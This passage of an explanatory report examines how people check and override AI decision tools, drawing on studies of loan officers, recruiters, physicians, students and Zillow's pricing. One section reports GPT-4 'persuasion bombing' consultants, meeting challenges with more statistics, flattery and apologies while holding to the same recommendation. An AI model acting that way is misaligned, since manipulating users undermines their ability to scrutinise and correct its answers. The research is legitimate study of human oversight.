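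When suppliers were competing for the same customer, discretion made credit risk worse, but these suppliers also gained more sales. Their judgement wasn't necessarily poor, because a supplier might sensibly accept some late payments to win a large order. The software was trained only to predict late payment, and an organisation that judged overrides by that measure alone would count such decisions as mistakes.

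The experiment was short and measured credit results, not suppliers' confidence. It also compared more discretion with less, so it can't show how people would perform against the best available software. It does suggest how a supplier could become overconfident in its own staff. If staff overrides work well for a few obscure customers, managers may assume that overrides help with all the others.

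### A lender that brought people back

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a study of a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). From 2016 to 2020, the lender's loan officers made the decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided every application with no human involvement. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and loan officers have had the final say.

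The researchers attribute the company's change of approach to changes in its market, not to having trusted AI too much. The AI may have been working as well as ever. Chinese regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of customers, for whom it expected soft information to matter more.

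The current AI model uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and people's spending. It recommends whether to approve a loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and length. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI in every respect:

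| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. The sample leaves out applications that were never approved, so this figure isn't the share of the AI's rejections that officers overruled. The company can't study the unapproved applications later, because privacy law stops it from keeping those records.

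The researchers calculated that the officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the company would have earned by following the AI. The first figure is real profit, but the second is an estimate, and the 9% difference depends heavily on how the researchers constructed that estimate.

In one example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. To estimate the profit under the AI's terms, the researchers assumed that a customer with half the limit would have borrowed half as much and repaid in the same pattern. The company would then have made 3,491 yuan on a loan of 50,000 at the AI's higher rate, so the researchers credited the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan.

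The officer's loan earned more in this example because it was twice as large. It earned 5.9% of the amount lent, while the AI's smaller loan would have earned 7.0%. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the AI's terms, it would have earned more by following the AI. The officer's decision was better only if the company would otherwise have left that money unused.

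The calculation also leaves out any money the AI would have saved by rejecting bad borrowers. When the AI had recommended rejecting a borrower, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. But they based this substitute borrower's repayments on the real borrower's, so if the real borrower failed to repay, the estimated profit under the AI fell too. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay, which limits the problem, but the average gain of 9% is still weak evidence that people improved on the AI.

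### What made officers' decisions better or worse

The differences between officers' decisions are more informative than the average, because the same assumptions apply to every decision. Officers reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of loans and raised it on the rest. Chen and colleagues examined when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. The table shows their results, converted to yuan per 100,000 yuan lent. For comparison, the average gain from human decisions was 209 yuan.

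| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| **Soft information** | |
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Notes are long | +370 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +220 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +220 |
| **Conflicts of interest and pressure** | |
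| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in loans approved | −700 |
| Application comes through staff in a remote area | −600 |
| **Possible distrust of the AI** | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −480 |
| **Fatigue** | |
| Decision falls just before or after a holiday | −380 |
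| Decision falls in the busiest hours of the day | −230 |

The soft information in the officers' notes was often specific. One wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a customer's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished, an explanation that might not appear alongside the debt in a database.

The gains from soft information were modest, however. In the busiest hours, from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., when about a quarter of the loans were approved, the average gain from having a person decide disappeared. A company that relies on human review as a safeguard may therefore get much less from it at some times of day than at others.

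The largest loss was on borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. The researchers interpret this as a sign of algorithm aversion, since officers should have known that the AI was better at such complicated cases. But officers may have trusted the AI as much as usual and been worse at these cases, as the car-loan underwriters were. The study's closest evidence of overconfidence is one officer's remark that after more than ten years' experience "we have better judgement than the model". The researchers didn't ask officers how likely their decisions were to succeed, so the study can't show how common that attitude was or whether it was justified.

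The evidence on conflicts of interest is the strongest. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that customers would have borrowed the same amount under the AI, up to its limit. All three measures of conflict and pressure still had a significant effect, but only two of the five measures of soft information and one of the four measures of distrust and fatigue did. Some of the apparent value of soft information may therefore come from larger loans rather than better choices of borrower.

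### When pay began to depend on defaults

Until mid-2024, the company had no formal way of judging its loan officers, and they had good reason to concentrate on approving as many loans as possible. On 1 July it began judging them equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

Officers then seemed to make better use of soft information. Notes about family support and business prospects were associated with significantly larger gains in the second half of the year than in the first. It no longer had a significant effect if the officer came from the same province as the borrower, or if the application came from a remote area. This is consistent with officers becoming less willing to do favours or accept doubtful paperwork once defaults could reduce their pay.

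But other problems got worse. Falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation. Losses grew on borrowers with other loans and on cases where officers asked for documents the AI had already processed. Fatigue had a significant effect only in the second half of the year. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were more worried about defaults relied less on the AI and found the decisions more tiring.

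If that is right, making people responsible for results can encourage them to investigate more carefully, but also to overrule software that has better information than they do. The evidence is fairly weak because the study compares two halves of one year at one company and has no similar group of officers whose pay stayed the same. Around the same time, the company also separated its loan department from the department that finds customers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve doubtful loans even without the new pay rules.

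## Does AI crowd out dissent and error-checking?

Once the Chinese lender began judging its officers on defaults, some of them seem to have trusted the AI less and rechecked documents it had already processed. A more common worry is that people with AI tools will check too little. An organisation can lose a check on a tool in three ways: nobody looks at the tool's answer, someone looks but copies it, or someone notices a mistake and keeps quiet. Each needs different evidence:

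| What goes wrong | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | Records of which cases staff reviewed, and for how long, before and after the tool arrived |
| People check but copy the tool | Their answers before they see the tool's, or the share of seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases) that they catch |
| People see a mistake but say nothing | What they report in private, compared with what they say in meetings |

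A fall in the number of overrides could be a sign of any of these, or of a tool that has become more accurate.

The three problems can do similar damage. Suppose five people on a committee review a proposal, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they read it independently and always speak up, the chance that someone raises the flaw is 83%. If each person who notices it speaks up only half the time, the chance falls to 56%. If they all rely on the same AI summary, so that either everyone notices the flaw or nobody does, it falls to 30%, even if they always speak up. A board that still believes its committee catches 83% of serious flaws is then overconfident.

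### When does a check stop paying for itself?

It can be sensible to stop checking an AI tool's answers. Suppose each check costs £10 and catches 60% of errors, and every uncaught error costs £1,000. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of £30 (0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000). If the tool improves until only 1% are wrong, a check saves an average of £6, which is £4 less than it costs. Checking saves more than it costs only while the error rate is above about 1.7%.

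A firm with 10,000 cases a month would therefore save £40,000 a month by dropping the check once the error rate had fallen to 1%. But it would also stop collecting the data that could reveal a later rise in errors. If the rate went back up to 5%, perhaps because the firm had taken on a new kind of customer, having no check would cost £200,000 a month more than having one. Managers would still expect 100 errors a month when there were 500, so they would be overconfident even though dropping the check was the right decision at the time.

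Continuing to check 500 random cases a month would cost £5,000. Reviewers would catch about 3 errors a month if the error rate was 1% and about 15 if it rose to 5%, so managers would probably notice the increase.

Even a firm that keeps checking everything can misread its records if reviewers begin to copy the tool. In both of these cases, reviewers report six errors in every 1,000 answers:

| Per 1,000 answers | Good tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, reviewers who mostly copy |
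|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 6 (60%) | 6 (12%) |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 44 |

In both cases, the reviewers save the firm £6,000 and cost it £10,000, so a manager might decide to drop the check. That would be reasonable with the good tool. With the poor one, a careful check would save £30,000, so the firm would do much better to get its reviewers checking carefully again. Copying can therefore lead a firm to drop a check it badly needs.

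The reviewer's incentives can make this more likely. She spends the time on each check, while the firm bears most of the losses from errors she misses. She may therefore stop checking carefully long before that is in the firm's interest.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort. In his mathematical model, a recruiter can either follow the tool or do extra work that always reveals the right answer. She does the extra work only if the chance that the tool is wrong, multiplied by the value of a right decision, outweighs the effort.

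Suppose checking is worth her effort only if the tool is wrong on more than 15% of candidates. If the tool is wrong on 20%, she checks them all and is always right. If a better tool is wrong on only 10%, she follows it without checking and is right 90% of the time. The better tool saves her effort but makes her decisions less accurate.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew how good at maths they were. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

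He randomly gave recruiters a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a nearly perfect one, or no tool. He told them how accurate their tool was, and they practised with feedback before the main test of 32 applications. These are the results after statistical adjustment, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| Tool | Right decisions | Decisions that followed the tool | Time per application |
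|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20.2 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 seconds |
| Nearly perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no tool. Those with the 85% tool spent 1.4 seconds less than those with no tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the weaker tool made recruiters work harder, but it doesn't show that the better tool made them work less than they would have without AI.

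The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in right decisions between the 75% and 85% groups was one percentage point (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a larger difference on a scale that also used recruiters' confidence, from 1 (wrong with extreme confidence) to 10 (right with extreme confidence). The group with the 75% tool scored 0.21 points higher, which was borderline statistically significant.

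But on this scale, anyone who is right more than half the time can score higher on average just by being more confident. If a recruiter is right about 75% of candidates, moving up one of the five confidence levels adds an average of half a point to her score, even if her decisions stay the same. Less than half a level of extra confidence could explain the whole difference between the groups' scores. The study did not compare stated confidence with the share of right decisions, so it doesn't show which group was better calibrated.

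The rates at which recruiters agreed with the tools also don't prove that they copied them. A recruiter who ignored the 85% tool and was right 72.3% of the time would still agree with it on about 66% of applications if their errors were unrelated. The actual figure, 74%, is only modestly higher. For the 75% tool, the same calculation gives 61%, and recruiters agreed with it less often than that.

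Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that recruiters with the 85%-accurate tool would have done much better by copying it every time. Overriding it reduced accuracy to about 74%. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that extra work always reveals the right answer, but without AI these recruiters were less accurate than either tool alone. Making them more attentive would have helped only if it enabled them to recognise the tool's mistakes.

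Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions described the two tools in different words as well as different numbers, saying, for example, that one had performed "very well" and the other "well". Recruiters might have been responding to this wording, in which case a firm could keep its better tool and describe its limits more plainly.

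More experienced recruiters gained more from the 75% tool than less experienced ones did, but less from the nearly perfect tool (10.9 percentage points, compared with 16.8). Their habit of thinking independently seems to have helped them when the tool was often wrong, but limited their gains when it was almost always right.

### Arguing with a language model

People can check a chatbot's answer by questioning it, but the reply may be more persuasive than informative. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg of MIT, analysed all 4,339 prompts and the model's replies.

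When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it. At first, its replies contained more statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises to be more careful, but still recommended the same brand. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider range of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

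The study is useful evidence of the pressure a reviewer can face, but it doesn't show how often the consultants gave in to a wrong answer or whether they became more confident. Downes, a critic of the study, points out that it used a 2023 model and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, some of the answers GPT-4 kept defending may have been reasonable.

Models can also accept false claims too easily. *Study*, a University of Arizona news article by Kelley, describes tests of how seven models responded to misinformation and argument during long conversations. The oldest, GPT-3.5, was the most likely to reaffirm false information. All seven models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

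Challenging a model's answer reveals little about whether it is right if the model defends every answer or concedes every one. Suppose a chatbot's first answers are right 80% of the time, and when users challenge them, it sticks to 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. An answer that survives a challenge is then right about 82% of the time, so a consultant who comes away 95% sure has become overconfident by trying to check. Looking up the chatbot's figures in the company's accounts would be a much better test, because the accounts don't depend on how well the chatbot argues.

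### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

AI can also remove a check if people ask it questions they would once have asked a colleague. A colleague might know about a problem that isn't in any document, or might notice a mistake in their own work because of the question. Human Resources Director's *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice* (2026) reports a survey by ELMO in which one in seven employees said they trusted AI over their colleagues. The figure doesn't show how many conversations AI has replaced, and ELMO sells software to personnel departments.

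An experiment with real money suggests that a preference for AI advice doesn't always affect decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery to win £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss this with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. A donation has no correct answer, so the experiment didn't measure accuracy or calibration. The human advisers were also strangers, while a colleague may have expert knowledge or have to live with the decision.

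Colleagues are an imperfect check too. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that earlier research on human advisers found that people sometimes dismissed good advice or gave too much weight to bad advice. Replacing a colleague with AI does the most harm when it removes knowledge or disagreement that the AI can't supply. For instance, the executives who discussed Nvidia's shares with their peers lowered their forecasts, while those who consulted ChatGPT raised them.

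There is much less direct evidence about whether AI makes people keep their doubts to themselves. It might, partly because their bosses trust it more than they do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, conducted by the research company Charter. A third of managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees. An analyst who doubts an AI forecast may therefore have to contradict both the forecast and a manager who believes it.

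But the survey measured trust in AI, not whether people keep their doubts to themselves. An executive who trusts AI more might still welcome objections, or might be right to trust it on subjects they know little about. To measure silence, researchers could give teams an AI analysis with a deliberate error, count how many people mention the error in the meeting, and then ask each member privately whether they had noticed it. The private answers are needed to distinguish people who hid their doubts from people who had none.

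### Could managers lose the judgement they need?

Over time, heavy use of AI might also make people worse at recognising its mistakes. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues make a similar argument in the *Academy of Management Review*, summarised in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). They focus on the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. If managers under heavy time pressure use AI as a shortcut, they may stop asking important questions or seeking other views, and gradually lose some of this wisdom. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling".

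They also describe the opposite process, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers who have to justify their decisions can use AI to challenge their assumptions and consider alternatives. When the AI can't adequately explain an answer, managers have to work out the reasons themselves, which may improve their judgement.

According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, the paper was published online on 25 August and presents a model of how AI might affect judgement and under what conditions. It doesn't measure how much judgement any group of managers has lost. Testing the model would require following managers who use AI in different ways and giving them some decisions to make without it.

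If the theory is right, a loss of judgement would also make checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is worth paying for when more than 1.7% of answers are wrong. If she caught only 30%, more than 3.3% of answers would have to be wrong. A firm might then find that its reviewers no longer justified their cost, even though the tool had not improved.

The prediction about accountability is plausible but may be too simple, because holding the Chinese lender's officers accountable for defaults seems to have improved some of their decisions and worsened others.

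### Zillow's home-buying business

The property website Zillow shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company trusted its algorithm too much or overruled it too often. In 2018 Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes to renovate and resell. It closed the business in November 2021 and laid off a quarter of its staff. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Lawsuit Accuses Zillow Execs Of Misleading Shareholders*, Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million in its third-quarter results, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

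Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that the company's error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible" (The Real Deal, 2021). This is unusually direct evidence of overprecision in an organisation, because Barton was admitting that Zillow had expected its forecasts to vary less. But he was explaining a costly failure to investors, and may have preferred to blame an unpredictable market rather than his own decisions.

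Earlier that year, Zillow had reduced the part people played in some of its offers. A 2022 order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, describes how Zillow priced its offers. The process began with the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value, which a pricing expert then adjusted. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow announced that the Zestimate would serve as the initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step. The company said in a press release that this showed "the confidence we have in the Zestimate".

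In their main allegations, the shareholders say that Zillow was then missing its targets for buying homes and had concluded that its model was underestimating how fast prices were rising. In a programme called Project Ketchup, it allegedly added "overlays" that raised its offers well above the prices suggested by both its algorithm and its pricing analysts. According to the complaint, offers rose by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021, and Zillow overpaid for thousands of homes. It then allegedly tried to save money on renovations until contractors began refusing work, which left Zillow with a backlog of unsold homes.

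On a home worth $400,000, an increase of 4% to 8% would be $16,000 to $32,000. In September 2021, Zillow's chief operating officer told investors that the company had made a return of about 5.8% per home in the second quarter, or about $23,000 on the same home, and that "a good chunk" of this came from rising house prices. A rising market can make a poor pricing system look good, because a company that overpays by 4% can still sell the home for more than it paid if prices then rise by 6%. Zillow's good results that spring were therefore weak evidence that its prices had been right.

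According to the allegations, Zillow's analysts were still suggesting prices, but executives who wanted to buy more homes overruled both the analysts and the software. If that is true, deference to an algorithm doesn't fully explain Zillow's problem, and adding more pricing experts would have done little good if executives could overrule them too. The executives may have been overconfident about how fast prices would rise or how quickly they could resell the homes, or they may have knowingly taken a large risk to grow.

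These remain allegations. In December 2022 the judge allowed most of the case to continue, but at that stage he had to accept the shareholders' factual claims as true. He held that Zillow's statements about its algorithms could have misled investors if people were adding overlays to its prices, according to Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that an August 2024 order allowed the investors to sue as a group and that the trial is due in September 2027.

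### Distrust can lead to more checking

AI doesn't always reduce checking. Scores made the Colombian bank's credit committees work harder, and in some companies managers now spend time correcting what their colleagues produce with AI. In an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American workers by the business website Founder Reports, 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied on AI too heavily, compared with 38% of staff who weren't managers. The Miami Herald's *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds* puts the figure at 63% for senior executives. Managers see more of other people's work, so the difference doesn't prove that checking has moved up the hierarchy, and the survey can't show how many mistakes managers missed.

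Samuel Meyers and colleagues provide stronger evidence that AI use can make managers suspicious. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes their research, published in *The Leadership Quarterly*. In the first study, workers wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The researchers then told 392 experienced managers whether detection software had classified the post as the worker's own, AI-generated or copied from someone else. The managers decided whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it.

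The probability that a manager relied on the worker's report about their time was 68% when the worker had written the post alone, 24% when they had used AI and 11% when they had plagiarised. The managers never saw the posts, so these figures measure trust in the worker's report, not in AI-generated work.

The gap may also overstate how much trust fell. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for verifying. Relying therefore paid more on average only if the report had more than a two-thirds chance of being honest. If managers had put that chance at 70% for workers who wrote their own posts and 60% for AI users, that 10-point difference would have been enough to switch all of them from relying to verifying. Whether managers were right to be suspicious depends on how many workers in each group exaggerated.

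The results still count against the idea that AI automatically makes managers less careful. Managers who used AI also trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference. But the loss of trust was no longer statistically significant when an organisation's policy explicitly encouraged AI use. Managers may therefore be least inclined to check up on AI users in the companies that promote AI most. That might be reasonable, since using an approved tool is no sign of dishonesty, but approval doesn't make the tool's answers more accurate.

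Distrust can also lead people to hide their use of AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which trust fell when someone disclosed that they had used AI. *Laut Studie* (2026), a German news report on the study by Meyers and colleagues, says researchers fear that more people will use AI secretly. A reviewer who doesn't know that AI wrote a report may not think to check whether its sources exist. A manager who has never seen a mistake attributed to AI may conclude that the firm's AI tools rarely make mistakes.

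## Which changes to a single decision help people catch AI errors?

Reviewers who know that an answer came from AI can still miss its mistakes. An organisation can try to prevent this by changing how they make each decision. It could ask for their own answer before showing the tool's, require a reason for accepting the advice, show how reliable the advice is in that case, explain the advice, or have someone argue against it. Researchers have tested all five changes, sometimes on professionals and sometimes on online volunteers, but they have mostly measured accuracy or reliance rather than calibration.

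### More selective or just more suspicious?

Any change that makes people reject more advice will help them avoid some of a tool's errors, but they may reject more good advice too. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice, and staff follow it 90% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The table shows what three possible changes would do to the number of right decisions in 1,000 cases:

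| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions if 10% of advice is wrong | Right decisions if 50% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 70% | 840 | 600 |
| Staff distrust all advice more | 80% | 60% | 760 | 600 |
| Staff reject much more bad advice and a little more good advice | 85% | 50% | 815 | 675 |
| Staff reject only more bad advice | 90% | 50% | 860 | 700 |

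Staff who distrust all advice more are no better at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between how often they accept each is still 20 points. In the next row the gap grows to 35 points, so they have become more selective. But if only 10% of the advice is wrong, they still make more mistakes than before, because they reject more good advice, which is nine times as common as bad advice. Experimenters often make half of the advice wrong so that they can observe enough errors. This can make a design look better than it would be with a tool that is usually right.

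Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Better reliance doesn't guarantee better calibration, because people's confidence can still rise faster than their accuracy.

Something similar may have happened in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. It tested a permanent warning about relying on the AI, highlights on words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

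### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the tool's answer will probably start from that judgement instead.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested when to show AI answers to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, while others gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed, even though it was more accurate than the radiologists. Answering first did not take them longer.

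These radiologists seem to have become anchored to their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague. Disagreement with a more accurate tool is a good reason to ask for one, so answering first may have made them overconfident. But the experiment was small, and the researchers chose X-rays that experts often disagreed about.

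A larger trial with doctors also found no clear advantage in answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference of 3 points that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, with a confidence interval from 1 to 16.

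Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that could also be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

GPT-4 scored 87% alone, so the physicians had little to gain from being shielded from its influence. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how answering first affects how well people catch errors. Nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident, but this doesn't show whether the increase was justified.

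In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they seem to have influenced it anyway. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's answers, and 3% when it had not. A physician who took that agreement as confirmation would be counting her own opinion twice. The hospital could avoid this by giving the model only the case and combining the two answers afterwards.

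Recording a first answer doesn't always make people stick to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment and then moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, and the AI influenced them more when they were short of time. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues also judged each case first, but moved only about a tenth of the way. Recording first answers may therefore be more useful for measuring a tool's influence on staff than for keeping that influence at the right level.

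### Requiring a reason

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Researchers call such methods "cognitive forcing functions". They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a planned pause can interrupt a hasty decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) is the best-known early test with AI. It asked 199 online workers to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to do something first, such as wait or make their own choice.

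When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, and those with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% without a forcing design and 27% with one, but 49% among people with no AI. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%), which implies that it fell from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. At those rates, the forcing designs would slightly reduce overall accuracy for a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time.

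Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The designs worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating.

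The most encouraging recent result comes from students. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students on an American data science course write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. For example, one recommended a theory with invented references, and another misinterpreted what a result would mean. The main comparison covered 129 students, some of whom had to write a reason for every suggestion they accepted or rejected:

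| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. But many of their reasons were superficial, and some students lacked the knowledge to recognise a flaw. The study did not measure how confident the students were.

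Students had to justify both acceptances and rejections, which probably matters. A firm that asks for a reason only when staff override a tool makes agreeing with it quicker than overriding it, which could increase over-reliance.

The less often the tool is wrong, the more time staff spend writing reasons for each error they catch. Suppose each reason takes 30 seconds to write and staff respond as these students did. Staff would spend just over eight hours writing reasons for 1,000 suggestions. If 10% of the suggestions were flawed, they would accept 24 fewer flawed ones, which works out to about 21 minutes of writing for each error avoided. That would be worthwhile for a clause in a large contract, but too long for the wording of an email.

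### A traffic light for each recommendation

A warning for each case could direct people's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues had found in an earlier trial that ChatGPT's errors misled trained physicians. They tested such warnings in a second trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

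The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average across three AI models from different families. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

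In the team's earlier trial, errors in half of the cases reduced scores by 14 points, so the benefit may be about half the size of the harm. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the benefit could be too small to matter.

The result doesn't show which part of the treatment worked, because the treatment group saw both parts and the control group saw neither. The test results may have made physicians more careful about every case, while the traffic lights may have shown them where to look. The lights also depended on ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests. The trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences says the light would be red if the average rating was below that accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. To separate the effects, the researchers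 would need two more groups, one that saw only the test results and one that saw only the lights.

Better judgement and general distrust could also produce the same average gain. In a trial where half of the advice is flawed, the average would rise by 7.6 points if scores rose by 15.2 points on cases with flawed advice and stayed the same on the others. It would also rise by 7.6 points if scores rose by 20 points on cases with flawed advice and fell by 4.8 points on cases with sound advice. If only 10% of the advice were flawed, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.3.

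### When the rating models make the same mistake

A traffic light can do harm if the rating models make the same errors as the adviser. Agreement between the three models is then weak evidence that the advice is safe, and a physician may see a reassuring light next to dangerous advice.

In the registered plan, the three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. The trial may understate the risk of using the same model for both, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose. GPT-5.1 might easily detect an error that it would never have made, but it would probably be worse at detecting its own mistakes. Models from other companies might share some of those mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues found on simple questions.

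Suppose physicians catch 40% of an AI tool's errors without a light, 60% when the light is red, and 20% when it isn't, because they relax. If the light is red for 80 of 100 errors, they catch 52, compared with 40 without the light. If it is red for only 40, they catch 36. A hospital would therefore need to test the light on real errors made by its tool.

The trial measured how well physicians reasoned, not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Physicians can read the lights quickly, but the hospital has to run three models for every recommendation.

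### Do calibrated probabilities change what people do?

A simpler cue is the probability the tool gives, corrected to match its record. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this correction affects decisions. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then could change their rating after seeing the chance that the borrower would repay.

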